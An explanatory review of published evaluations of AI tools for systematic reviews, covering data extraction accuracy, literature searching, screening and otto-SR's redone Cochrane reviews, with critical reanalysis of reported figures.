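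Models have had mixed results in correcting and standardising names. GPT-4 corrected 16 misspelled names of species, genera or families in the pest abstracts, all of them properly, but GPT-4o failed on some misspelled mouse strains, and the bee pipeline standardised species names inconsistently. A model that copies an outdated name from an old paper has read the paper correctly, but the database then lists one species under two names, as the chatbots did with the armyworm parasitoid *Chelonus insularis*, and splits the evidence between them. A model may know the current name, but looking it up in a maintained list of synonyms is safer. Curators already use dictionaries for each species to recognise gene names.

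## Extracting data from medical studies: accuracy against expert-coded datasets

Published accuracy figures for AI extraction of data from medical studies range from 0% to 100%. Differences between models explain only part of this spread, and the choice of data fields and the strictness of marking often matter more. Most tests are retrospective. Researchers take the articles from a finished review, have a model fill in a table, and compare it with the table people made.

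### One field from start to finish

Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, tested a pipeline the UK Health Security Agency had built around Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024. They used 24 studies from the agency's review of measures against COVID-19 other than drugs and vaccines.

One field was the setting, which the reviewers defined as the type of place, such as a school, and its location. The prompt asked for the setting and suggested "country, city, or specific location". Software split the article into passages, picked out those closest in meaning to the prompt and gave them to the model, which wrote a short answer into a spreadsheet. Two reviewers then compared the answer with the entry in the published review. In an example from their marking rules, a study took place in Glasgow and the model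 gave the setting as a city in Scotland. This counts as a minor error because it is less precise than the reference but wouldn't change the review's results. The reviewers also decided whether each error was acceptable, meaning that a person might reasonably have made it.

Of 173 entries, 42% were accurate, 28% had minor errors and 21% had major ones. Most of the rest were missing, and only two were made up. The reviewers accepted 68% of the entries overall. They accepted 92% of those on the setting and the study's objective, but only 50% on outcomes and 46% on the measures tested.

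Some of the poor results probably come from the prompts. For the study period, the reviewers wanted dates, but the prompt asked for the duration and gave "10 weeks" as an example. The reference entry for one trial, on daily testing in English schools, gives the length and the start and end dates. An answer of "10 weeks" would have followed the prompt but lacked the dates. The reviewers accepted only 54% of the answers for this field, and the model gave no answer for 7 of the 24 studies.

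### Four models and 91 neuroimaging articles

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models extracted data from 91 articles on AI in brain imaging. On 2 February 2026, they gave the articles' plain text to Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The researchers had sorted the 22 fields to be extracted into three groups by difficulty. One prompt defined all the fields and told the models to write "not reported" where an article lacked the information. Overall exact-match scores ranged from 46.5% for GPT-5.2 to 56.4% for Gemini. Sanlier and colleagues later marked the same answers again by meaning.

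| Difficulty | Examples of fields | Exact match, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Low (7 fields) | Year, type of AI, study design | 88.9–92.9% |
| Medium (8 fields) | Journal, country, type of scan | 47.0–63.3% |
| High (7 fields) | Sample size, model architecture, type of validation | 2.7–15.5% |

Sulaimanov and colleagues conclude that the simple fields are ready for automation and that experts must still extract the difficult ones. These scores are weak evidence for the second conclusion, though it may be sensible. The models scored 0% on each article's main performance measure because the reference coded it differently, for example as a percentage instead of a decimal, or as one value instead of several. They also scored only 29 to 34% on the journal's name, even though it normally appears on an article's first page.

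Another difficult field records whether the article clearly describes how the researchers divided their data for training and testing. The answer is yes or no, so random guessing would be right about half the time, but the models scored between 3.3 and 31.9%. The model that scored 3.3% nearly always gave the opposite answer or wrote the answer in another form, probably because it used a different definition of "clearly" or a different code.

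The later marking shows how large this effect is. It found every model right on at least 80.5% of all items, so even if every error were in the difficult fields, the models would have been right on at least 39% of those.

The test may also understate what the models could do. The researchers did not turn on the models' reasoning modes or supply figures or table layouts. Companies have since released newer versions of most of these models.

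The counts of blank answers are more reliable than the accuracy scores, because an incorrect "not reported" can't be a correct answer in different wording. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly wrote "not reported" for 26 of 2,002 items, compared with 80 for Sonar Pro, 92 for Gemini and 101 for GPT-5.2. A model that rarely leaves blanks isn't necessarily safer, because a reviewer can find and fill a blank quickly, while a wrong value looks like any other. The researchers did not check how many of the wrong values were invented.

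### Two models in an orthopaedic review

Two of the same models scored much higher when surgeons graded their answers by meaning. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro eight studies of children and adolescents who needed a second operation on a torn knee ligament. Each model filled in 48 fields per study, or 384 in total. GPT-5.2 got 328 fully correct and Gemini got 326, about 85% each. The two runs cost $3.22 together, and the slower one took about 36 minutes.

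An answer counted as fully correct only if it included every detail, such as the mean, the standard deviation and the range. GPT-5.2 gave incomplete answers for 31 fields and wrong ones for 25. Vivekanantha and colleagues consider the incomplete answers minor because a reviewer who has the mean can quickly find the rest. That is true if someone checks the answers, but a meta-analysis can't use a mean without some measure of its spread.

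The researchers tested whether a second model could make up for the first one's errors. They report that at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields, or 95.1%. But their table of results adds up to 339 fields, or 88%, and so do their counts for the separate groups of fields. With the lower figure, the second model adds only about three percentage points.

The two models mostly failed on the same fields. Both fell short on 45 fields, compared with about 8 expected if their errors had been independent. They gave the same answer for 342 fields, and 27 of those answers were incomplete. A reviewer who checked only the disagreements would miss those 27.

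The 85% may be slightly too high, because the resident surgeon who marked the answers had also verified the reference and knew which answers came from the models. The sample was also small, with eight studies on one operation.

### Missing values and better prompts

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested how well language models extract the numbers used in a meta-analysis. They took 58 randomised trials from six published meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics, and extracted the reference data from the trials themselves. In April 2025, they tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, none of which is still a leading model. Gemini also graded the answers, without being told which model had written each one. Two people checked 900 of its grading decisions and agreed with 96.1%.

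With a general prompt, the models were usually right when they gave a statistical result (precision 86 to 94%) but found only 21 to 45% of the results in the reference. Missing values made up 87.8% of all errors across the study. The researchers tried three ways of improving this:

- Asking the model to review its own answer raised recall by 1.8 percentage points on average.
- Merging the answers of the three models raised it by 5.9 points.
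- Customising the prompt to the topic and naming the outcomes to look for raised it by 14.8 points, with almost no loss of precision.

The customised prompts helped most with statistical results, where Gemini's recall rose from 45 to 76%. The reference contained only the outcomes that each meta-analysis had used, and the general prompt did not say which ones. The 21 to 45% recall with that prompt therefore partly measures how well a model can guess which outcomes the reviewers wanted. The customised prompts make a fairer comparison with people, because human extractors always get a form that lists the fields.

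Li and colleagues then proposed three tiers of automation and set targets for each. The table compares these targets with the highest average recall any model reached across all the trials, and with the precision of the same run.

| Tier | Fields | Target recall, precision | Best result: recall, precision | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study information, such as authors, location and patients | 80%, 90% | 84%, 89% | Glances at flagged items |
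| 2 | Study quality, such as randomisation and blinding | 85%, 95% | 78%, 95% | Interprets the model's suggestions |
| 3 | Statistical results | 90%, 95% | 76%, 95% | Confirms every value |

No combination of model and prompt met both targets in any tier, although the first tier came close. The tiers reflect the harm an error can do more than the difficulty of extracting each field. With customised prompts, Gemini found slightly more of the statistical results than of the items on study quality. It still makes sense to put statistics in the strictest tier because a wrong effect size, unlike a misspelled author name, changes the pooled estimate.

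### Repeated runs

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt on different days. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, using 36 studies from Japan's 2024 guidelines on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They ran ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times, two to six weeks apart, starting in May 2024. These models are now more than two years old.

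For background information, such as the study design and the patients' characteristics, 82 to 92% of entries were marked free of error. For outcomes, such as the number of deaths, the figure was 81% for Claude, 64% for ChatGPT and 28% for Gemini. Outcomes scored lower partly because they were marked more strictly. A background entry passed if about 80% of its information was right, while an outcome entry needed every number to be right.

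The answers were the same in all three sessions for 76 to 91% of background entries but only 45 to 66% of outcome entries. The researchers used the models' public websites, where companies can update a model without notice, so updates may explain some of the differences. Later models seem more consistent. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, GPT-5 answered eight questions about each of two cancer papers 30 times, and 92.3% of the answers were stable. Running an unstable model twice is an easy way for reviewers to find doubtful values, but it won't reveal an error that the model repeats.

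Oami and colleagues also tested two additions to the prompt. Asking the model to think step by step made little difference. Asking it to review its own answer raised Gemini's score on outcomes from 28% to 63% but did little for background entries. Nearly all of Gemini's errors on outcomes were missing values, so the review probably led it to fill in some that it had skipped. Extraction with the review took almost twice as long.

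### Elicit and other ready-made tools

Many reviewers use a product such as Elicit, which searches for papers and extracts data from them into a table, instead of writing their own prompts. Three retrospective tests of Elicit had very different headline results.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found that Elicit and ChatGPT both scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision, recall and F1. Seven extracted items (4%) were made up. They suggest that an AI tool could replace the second of two human extractors, who would instead compare the AI's data with the first extractor's.

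Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared Elicit with human extraction on seven variables in 20 randomised trials. Elicit's entry was equal to the human one in 20.7% of cases, contained more information in 29.3%, contained less in 45.7% and contradicted it in 4.3%. For treatment effects, which matter most in a meta-analysis, 95% of Elicit's entries were incomplete.

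The lowest accuracy comes from *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method*, which used published reviews on glaucoma. Elicit was accurate on 51.4% of 1,274 items, correct but imprecise on 13.7%, and wrong on 12.5%, and it missed 22.4%. ChatPDF, a tool for asking questions about a document, was accurate on 60.3%.

These results conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The share of values that contradicted the human entry or were made up by the tool was about 4% in two tests and 12.5% in the third. The headline figures differ more because many entries were incomplete and the researchers treated these differently. An error rate of 4 to 12.5% is lower than the roughly 15% for trained pairs of people, but the human figure also includes omissions, so the two are not directly comparable.

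General chatbots show the same pattern. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, GPT-5's standard and agent modes came close to human performance on items the articles stated outright, such as age and total sample size. They did worse on numerical results and details of the methods, and the agent mode sometimes duplicated sample sizes or inferred comorbidities. The Deep Research mode extracted only 11% of the outcomes the researchers had specified.

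A tool can also look perfect because of the fields it is tested on. One trial of an extraction tool for infectious disease studies reported 100% accuracy. Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, point out that the tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled in seven fields, such as theme, time and place. None of these fields required a numerical result, and an abstract would usually contain the answers.

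### The right number in the wrong place

Some errors are hard to catch because the number is in the article, but the model has attached it to the wrong group of patients, time point or outcome. In one example from Li and colleagues, the model recorded 32 patients in a control group that had 17. In another of their examples, it reported that 10% of patients were male, which was true of the whole trial, but the reference value was the 5% in the treated group. In the orthopaedic test, when a patient had two operations, the models often assigned a surgical technique to the wrong one.

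Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, measured how accuracy falls when a model must extract related items together. They tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, a large open model, on 52 papers from five fields, including medicine and agriculture, that report associations between variables such as body weight and eyesight. The models extracted single items first and then combinations, and an answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

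Averaged over both models, F1 was 0.72 for country and 0.70 for sample size. It fell to 0.26 for pairs of variables (which one predicts which), to 0.21 when the models also had to name the statistical method, and to 0.00 for complete records, with the conditions and effect size.

Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a record with six parts, each right 90% of the time, would be entirely right only 53% of the time. But two kinds of misplacement were common. Of the wrong answers on pairs of variables, 15.5% had the right variables with their roles reversed. This doesn't affect a simple correlation, which is the same in both directions, but it gives a regression coefficient the wrong meaning. Of the wrong answers to the two hardest tasks, 21.6% contained a correct pair but linked it to the wrong method, effect or condition, mostly in papers that analysed the same variables several times.

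The 0.00 is doubtful because it contradicts other results that Tan and D'Souza report for the same task, in which the models found an average of 45% of the records in papers with few results and 32% in papers with many. The task was also harder than ordinary extraction, because the models had to list every association in a paper, up to 78, while reviewers usually want a few that they have named in advance. The decline from single items to complete records is more convincing than the 0.00. Both models did better overall when they received one paper at a time instead of all the papers in a field together.

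An invented example shows how one extraction error can affect a meta-analysis. Three trials compare deaths on a new drug and on a placebo. A risk ratio below 1 means fewer deaths on the drug. The last row pools the trials using a fixed-effect meta-analysis, which assumes that the true effect is the same in all three. In the last column, the model has swapped the two groups in trial C.

| Trial | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Risk ratio, correct | Risk ratio, trial C swapped |
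|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 24 of 200 | 36 of 200 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 45 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Pooled (95% confidence interval) | | | 0.68 (0.53–0.89) | 0.94 (0.73–1.23) |

The correct data show about a third fewer deaths on the drug. After the swap, the reduction is only 6% and could easily be due to chance. Only 2 of the 12 extracted numbers are in the wrong place, so the table would still score 83% for accuracy, and a program that looked for each number in the articles would find them all. If the swap were in trial A instead, which carries only 14% of the weight, the risk ratio would be 0.83 (interval 0.64 to 1.08) and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

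A careful reviewer might notice that trial C's effect is in the opposite direction and check the article. A wrong time point would be harder to notice, because the effect would usually still be in the expected direction. The retrospective tests rarely count such errors separately. Oami and colleagues, for example, put wrong groups, outcomes and time points in the same category as other incorrect data.

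People make extraction errors too. Sanlier and colleagues cite a study that rechecked 201 reviews of treatment side effects and found at least one extraction error in 66.8% of the reviews' meta-analyses. The example suggests that a reviewer with limited time should first check which group, outcome and time point each number belongs to.

### Experts and models on microbes that may cause cancer

Reviewers also have to judge what a study shows, and experts often disagree about this. The test of GPT-5 on cancer papers concerned the unsettled question of whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Seven experts took part, and three of them answered a long questionnaire on each of 24 papers. In November 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the same questions.

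The researchers added each model to the three experts as if it were a fourth and checked whether agreement within the group fell. Agreement did not change significantly with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano, but it fell with either Gemini model. The test is lenient because three of the six pairs in a group of four are still pairs of experts, which halves the effect of a model that disagrees. Finding no significant change across 24 papers also doesn't prove that GPT-5 is as good as an expert.

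Where the Gemini models' answers differed from the expert coding, they were usually too lenient. The questionnaire listed ten criteria for deciding whether a microbe causes cancer, such as whether infection comes before the disease. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, which is weak evidence of cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 8 out of 10 and Flash gave it 10. Their explanations described the paper correctly but interpreted the criteria very broadly.

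The models rarely made up or distorted information. In 75 long answers each, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did so, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so twice, and GPT-5 Nano did so seven times. On questions about method, all four tended to leave out points the experts had raised, such as whether the sample was large enough.

The models were worst at spotting contradictions within a paper. A human reader had found 13. When the models read the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one of these, and the other models found none. GPT-5 also found five that the reader had missed and reported two that were not real. When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9.

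The researchers attribute the difference to the limit on how much text a model can process at once, but all four models could process far more than one paper and a questionnaire. Using short passages also narrowed down where the models had to look, which probably explains much of the improvement. A reviewer can't choose the right passage without already knowing where the contradiction is, but could have a model check a paper one table at a time, together with the text that describes it.

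## Repeating the search, screening and quality appraisal of finished reviews

Data extraction starts from studies that reviewers have already found and accepted. If a search misses a study or a screener rejects it, readers cannot tell from the finished table that it is missing. To measure how often AI tools lose studies at these steps, researchers hide a finished review's decisions, have the tool make them again, and compare the two sets.

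Researchers can test different steps of a finished review by changing what they give the AI tool. If they give it only the review's question, it has to find the studies itself. If they give it the records from the review's own search, it only has to pick out the eligible ones. To test quality appraisal, they give it the included studies and ask it to judge each one's risk of bias. These tests take little work because people have already made the decisions that the tool's answers are compared with, so one team can run them on many reviews.

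A finished review may have missed eligible studies, which weakens it as a benchmark. An eligible study that only the tool finds looks like a false positive until someone reads it. A study that both the tool and the reviewers missed isn't counted at all, so both look better than they are. Suppose 100 eligible studies exist, the reviewers found 90, and the tool finds 81 of those 90 and 4 of the other 10. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 85%. Researchers can correct for this only by rechecking a sample of the records that both the tool and the reviewers rejected.

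The tool also has only the review's published criteria. Reviewers settle many borderline cases in discussion and may never write their decisions down, so some of the tool's disagreements with them are not caused by misreading.

### Searching from the question alone

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, gave Elicit the questions of four recent reviews in February and March 2025. The reviews covered the harms of vaping for young people, the cost-effectiveness of programmes that promote physical activity, drugs that widen blood vessels in fertility treatment, and breast reconstruction after mastectomy. Elicit picks the 500 papers that best match a question from Semantic Scholar, a free index, scores each against a list of screening criteria, and includes those that score above a threshold. Lau and Golder edited the criteria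 to match the original reviews. When Elicit included studies that a review lacked, they asked the original review team to help decide whether the studies were eligible.

On average, Elicit included 39.5% of the known eligible studies, while the original reviews found 94.5%. The researchers also counted the studies that Elicit found but then rejected, so its search and screening can be assessed separately.

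| Review | Known eligible studies | Among Elicit's 500 papers | Included by Elicit | Found by the original review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 58 | 27 (47%) | 16 (28%) | 56 (97%) |
| Physical activity | 51 | 24 (47%) | 13 (25%) | 50 (98%) |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 40 (77%) | 36 (69%) | 48 (92%) |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 (53%) | 16 (36%) | 41 (91%) |

Elicit left out 125 of the original reviews' studies, most of them at the search stage, where 91 never reached its list of 500 papers. Semantic Scholar contained 76 of those 91, so the main problem was how Elicit ranked papers and how few it kept. The breast reconstruction team, by comparison, had read 6,308 titles and abstracts.

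Elicit excluded the other 34 studies during screening, often because the abstract left a detail unclear, such as the exact age range or which pregnancy outcomes the researchers had measured. A human screener would normally keep such a study and check the full text. One breast study met every criterion but was excluded because it scored 4.8 and the threshold required a score above 4.8. Elicit could also be too lenient. In the physical activity review, it included nine studies from before 2015, which the criteria explicitly ruled out.

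Lau and Golder see more promise in Elicit's precision, which averaged 41.8%, compared with 7.55% for the original searches. This comparison is unfair because Elicit's precision was measured after screening and that of the original searches before it. Before screening, about 5 to 8% of Elicit's 500 papers were eligible, slightly lower on average than for the original searches.

Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original reviews lacked. Four were fertility trials missing from both MEDLINE and Embase, the two largest medical indexes. This supports using Elicit to supplement a normal search, as Lau and Golder recommend.

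The extra studies also allow a rough estimate of how many studies both Elicit and the original reviewers missed. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking some animals and seeing what share of a later catch carries marks. In the breast reconstruction review, Elicit included 16 eligible studies, of which the original team had found 12, or 75%. If Elicit's 16 are a fair sample of all the eligible studies, the team found about 75% of them, and the true total is about 55 instead of 45. The numbers are small, and the assumption is doubtful because a study that is hard to find in one search is probably hard to find in another, which would make the true total higher still. For the other three reviews, the same method gives a recall of 88 to 92% for the original team.

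Elicit's own figures are much higher. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Pfizer and Elicit, tested Elicit's search on 888 Cochrane reviews and reported an average recall of 95.0%. The team used the titles of the published reviews as queries and counted only studies with a digital object identifier (DOI), which are probably easier to find. The reviews had an average of eight or nine such studies each, compared with 41 to 56 publications in the reviews that Lau and Golder used, and a ranked list of fixed length can capture a small set more easily. The 95% also covers only the search, so the comparable figures are the 47 to 77% in the table's third column. Elicit may also have improved in the year or more between the two tests.

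The share of relevant studies a search finds also depends heavily on how many results researchers count, and the conference abstract by Tang and colleagues doesn't give that number. In *Evaluating Elicit's Paper Search*, the company reports that Elicit's first 50 results included 60.3% of the relevant papers on BioASQ, a standard set of biomedical questions, compared with 47.4% for the next best of the five other systems it tested. Someone who reads only the first 50 results should therefore not expect to find 95% of the relevant studies.

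Using several AI search tools instead of one may not help much. Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all rely heavily on Semantic Scholar, according to a slide presentation by the EPPI Centre, a London group that develops review methods. All three are likely to miss a paper that Semantic Scholar doesn't index.

### Repeating the same search

People who run the same database search on the same day get the same list of papers. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots are as consistent. In August and September 2024, 13 librarians asked six chatbots for papers on two topics, diets low in bacteria and a way of teaching patients before they leave hospital. Several librarians gave each chatbot the same prompts, then asked for more papers up to three times.

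Most of the chatbots gave different librarians largely different papers. Of ChatGPT's 154 distinct references, 125 (81%) did not exist, compared with 3 of 46 for Perplexity and none for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians. Companies have since replaced these models, so these rates are out of date. Some of the variation between librarians' results came from using different versions of the same chatbot, which can still happen because users can't always tell which version they have.

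Lau and Golder ran each question through Elicit once, so their results don't show how much its list of papers would change if they repeated the search later. They consider its selection of the 500 papers less transparent and less reproducible than a database search. Hamilton and colleagues repeated ten published reviews and found that human searches are not perfectly reproducible either.

### Screening the review's own records

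Tools do much better when researchers give them the records from the original search. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews with 485 to 3,966 records each. The researchers refined the prompts for each review and prioritized recall. On titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90 to 100% of the eligible studies and would have saved reviewers from reading 62 to 97% of the records. Qwen 2.5 found only 77 to 89%. Each review had between 20 and 70 eligible studies, so one missed study could lower recall by up to five percentage points.

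Other tests gave results in the same range. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review*, GPT-4o screened records for 12 Cochrane reviews of drug treatments, with a recall of 89.4% and a precision of 49.2%. Tang and colleagues reported that Elicit screened abstracts from 108 Cochrane reviews with a recall of 96.9% and a precision of 70.1%. About 15% of the records in their test were eligible, a high share. If only 1% had been eligible, as in the physical activity review, Elicit's precision would have been about 12%.

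Some tools rank the abstracts by likely relevance and leave the decisions to people. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 and the screening program ASReview rank abstracts for a variety of Cochrane reviews. Both ranked some of the included studies low, and the researchers concluded that people still need to read every abstract. Ranking saves reading only if reviewers stop before the end of the list, which is unsafe when included studies are scattered near the bottom.

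The conclusion follows if a review must not miss any study, but human reviewers don't meet that standard. In the best-known trial, single reviewers who read every abstract missed around 13% of the relevant studies. A team that stops reading halfway down a good ranking might miss fewer, and comparing the two approaches directly would be more useful than requiring everyone to read everything. Ranking also helps teams that read the whole list, because reviewers who see most of the eligible studies in the first few days can start extracting data while someone else reads the rest.

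### SciLitBench: one review from screening to extraction

Most tests cover a single step, so they can't show how errors build up over a whole review. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) follows one review through abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The review is about how researchers use AI to automate literature reviews, so it includes many medical papers but doesn't address a biological or medical question. Zabaleta and Lin tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and rerun later, and published their labels, prompts and results.

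The search returned 42,981 records. The researchers labelled 2,000 of them by hand, of which 52 were relevant, and used most of these to score the models. They tried three prompts: a general question about whether the paper was relevant, the same question with the inclusion criteria, and a version that also listed what to exclude. They scored the results with F2, which resembles F1 but gives recall more weight than precision:

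F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Adding the inclusion criteria raised the average F2 by 17.0%, and adding the exclusions as well raised it by 28.8%. The gain varied greatly between models.

| Model | General question | With inclusion criteria | With exclusions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.251 | 0.497 | 0.786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.421 | 0.598 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.686 | 0.681 | 0.697 |
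| Qwen3 14B | 0.761 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.706 | 0.567 | 0.565 |

Detailed criteria greatly improved the Llama models' results, while the gpt-oss and Qwen models did about as well with the general question, and sometimes better. Using detailed criteria is still sensible, because a reviewer can't know in advance which kind of model they have. Showing the models examples of correct decisions did not help on average.

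Combining models worked better than using one. Zabaleta and Lin chose a voting rule that found every relevant record in the test set, with a precision of 27.5%. The rule then passed 4,165 of the other 40,981 records, and reading these by hand found another 1,767 relevant papers. This reduced the reading by about 90%.

The rule's recall fell below 100% on new records. The researchers chose it because it missed nothing in the test set, which contained at most 52 relevant records, and a rule chosen this way will usually do worse on new records. They read a random sample of 500 of the 36,816 records that the models had rejected and found two relevant ones. They describe this 0.4% rate as low, but across all the rejected records it would mean about 147 missed papers, against 1,819 found, and a recall of about 93%. With only two misses in the sample, the recall could plausibly be anywhere from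 77 to 99%, which may still be better than a single human screener.

The full-text scores are even higher but less informative. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had perfect recall, a precision of 91.0% and an F2 of 0.981. But 172 of the 200 hand-labelled papers were relevant, since they had already passed abstract screening, so accepting every paper would have given an F2 of about 0.97. When the researchers applied Llama 3.3 to the remaining 812 papers, it rejected only 27, and they then had to remove 57 of those it had accepted. Even if all 27 rejections were correct, it caught only about a third of the irrelevant papers.

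Hardware limits caused some of the low scores at this stage. To fit gpt-oss 120B on a single graphics chip, the researchers limited how much text it could take in, and its F2 fell as low as 0.009. The smaller gpt-oss 20B, which could take in more text, scored between 0.78 and 0.94. Many models also did not answer with a plain yes or no, so a second model converted their replies.

For data extraction, the researchers filled in six fields for each of the 888 included papers. The table shows the best score any model reached on each field.

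| Field | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Publication year | Accuracy | 97% |
| Research domain | Jaccard overlap | 70% |
| Step of the review that the paper automates | Jaccard overlap | 61% |
| Computational approach | Jaccard overlap | 37% |
| Evaluation results | Recall | 30% |
| Limitations | Recall | 25% |

The pattern is the same as in the tests on medical articles. For the last two fields, a language model checked whether each extracted statement matched one in the human table, and the researchers corrected its results using a hand-labelled sample.

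Precision alone could be very misleading on these two fields. Llama 3 70B had the highest precision of any model for evaluation results, at 91.5%, but it missed nearly all of them, with a recall of 1.2%. It can process only about 6,000 words at a time, so it probably saw only the beginning of most papers.

Finally, Zabaleta and Lin used Llama 3.3 70B for all the steps on 1,000 papers. It kept 97.6% of the relevant records at the abstract stage, and 33 papers reached extraction. The model got every field right for only 4 of the 33 (12%). This is a strict test, because 12% would correspond to about 70% accuracy per field if all six fields counted and errors were independent. Still, it shows that a pipeline can keep nearly all the relevant records at abstract screening and produce a table in which most rows contain an error.

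These results probably understate what current systems can do, because the models are open ones from 2024 and 2025. The reference also has weaknesses. The researchers relabelled 250 abstracts after 8 to 12 weeks and agreed with their earlier decisions on 99.6% of them, but no second person labelled the records independently, so a misreading of the criteria made both times would go unnoticed. Llama 3.3 also suggested some of the categories for the extraction table, which may have favoured it slightly.

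### otto-SR: beating human reviewers

The strongest claims for AI in systematic reviews come from otto-SR, a system that Christian Cao, then a medical student at the University of Toronto, developed with colleagues. They first published their results in June 2025, in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, and later revised them. According to *Otto-SR*, a librarian's guide on UBC Wiki, the system uses GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction, both OpenAI models from early 2025. The revised paper tests the system in four phases.

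| Phase | Material | otto-SR | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% recall, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% recall, 98.1% specificity |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement coefficients of 0.74 to 0.98 | None |
| Redoing Cochrane reviews | 146,276 records from 12 reviews | 114 eligible studies | 64 found by the original authors |

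In the first two phases, the human comparison group was graduate-level researchers who repeated the same tasks. Screening was scored against the original reviews' decisions after full-text screening, so the original review teams would have scored 100% by definition. The test therefore measures how well outsiders can reproduce those decisions from the written criteria, not whether otto-SR screens better than the people who know the review best.

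The human recall of 81.7% is also low. Even volunteers screening alone in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues had higher recall, but they wrongly passed more than 20% of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with only 1.9% for the researchers in Cao's test. The researchers probably screened much more strictly, which may explain some of their misses. They may also have judged full texts, which would make it easier to reject irrelevant studies. Otto-SR reached its higher recall with almost the same specificity, so its advantage in this test is real, but the size of the gap would have been different with stricter or more lenient human screeners.

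In data extraction, otto-SR made errors on 6.9% of items and the human extractors on 20.3%, somewhat more than the pairs in the 2019 trial of extraction methods. Cao and colleagues had blinded adjudicators settle the reference values instead of accepting the original reviews' tables as correct, which makes this one of the better-designed extraction tests. If the adjudicators looked only at disputed values, though, errors that otto-SR shared with the original reviewers would still count as correct.

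### Twelve Cochrane reviews redone

In the last phase, Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analysis of all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library. The system wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. With the usual method of interpolating between reviews, an upper quartile of 0.25 means that it wrongly excluded no studies in nine reviews and at least one in each of the other three.

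The gap between the 114 eligible studies and the 64 in the original reviews is surprisingly large. If the original reviewers had missed all 50 extra studies, they would have found only 56% of the eligible ones. Human reviewers in the screening phase found 81.7%, and at that rate 64 studies would imply a true total of about 78. The remaining 36 or so need another explanation. Some may be newer than the original reviews, because the team updated the searches as well as repeating them. The original reviewers may have seen others and rejected them under a narrower reading of their criteria. The June 2025 abstract describes the extra studies as probably missed and gives a median of 2.0 per review. If otto-SR added 50, the average must be about four, so a few reviews probably account for most of the gap.

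The changes made two meta-analyses statistically significant and caused one to lose significance. A quarter of the reviews changed in this way, which is a lot given that none of the ten health reviews that Hamilton and colleagues repeated did so after the team had corrected its own errors. Clinicians would want to know exactly which studies made the difference and whether the original authors accept them as eligible.

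People also did much of the work behind these results. In the revised version, two people reviewed every discrepancy before otto-SR's output went into the meta-analyses. This may have been a large job, because if otto-SR had the same specificity as in the screening phase, it would have wrongly passed about 3,000 of the 146,276 records, which people would have had to remove to arrive at the 114. The results therefore don't show what otto-SR would have concluded without careful checking.

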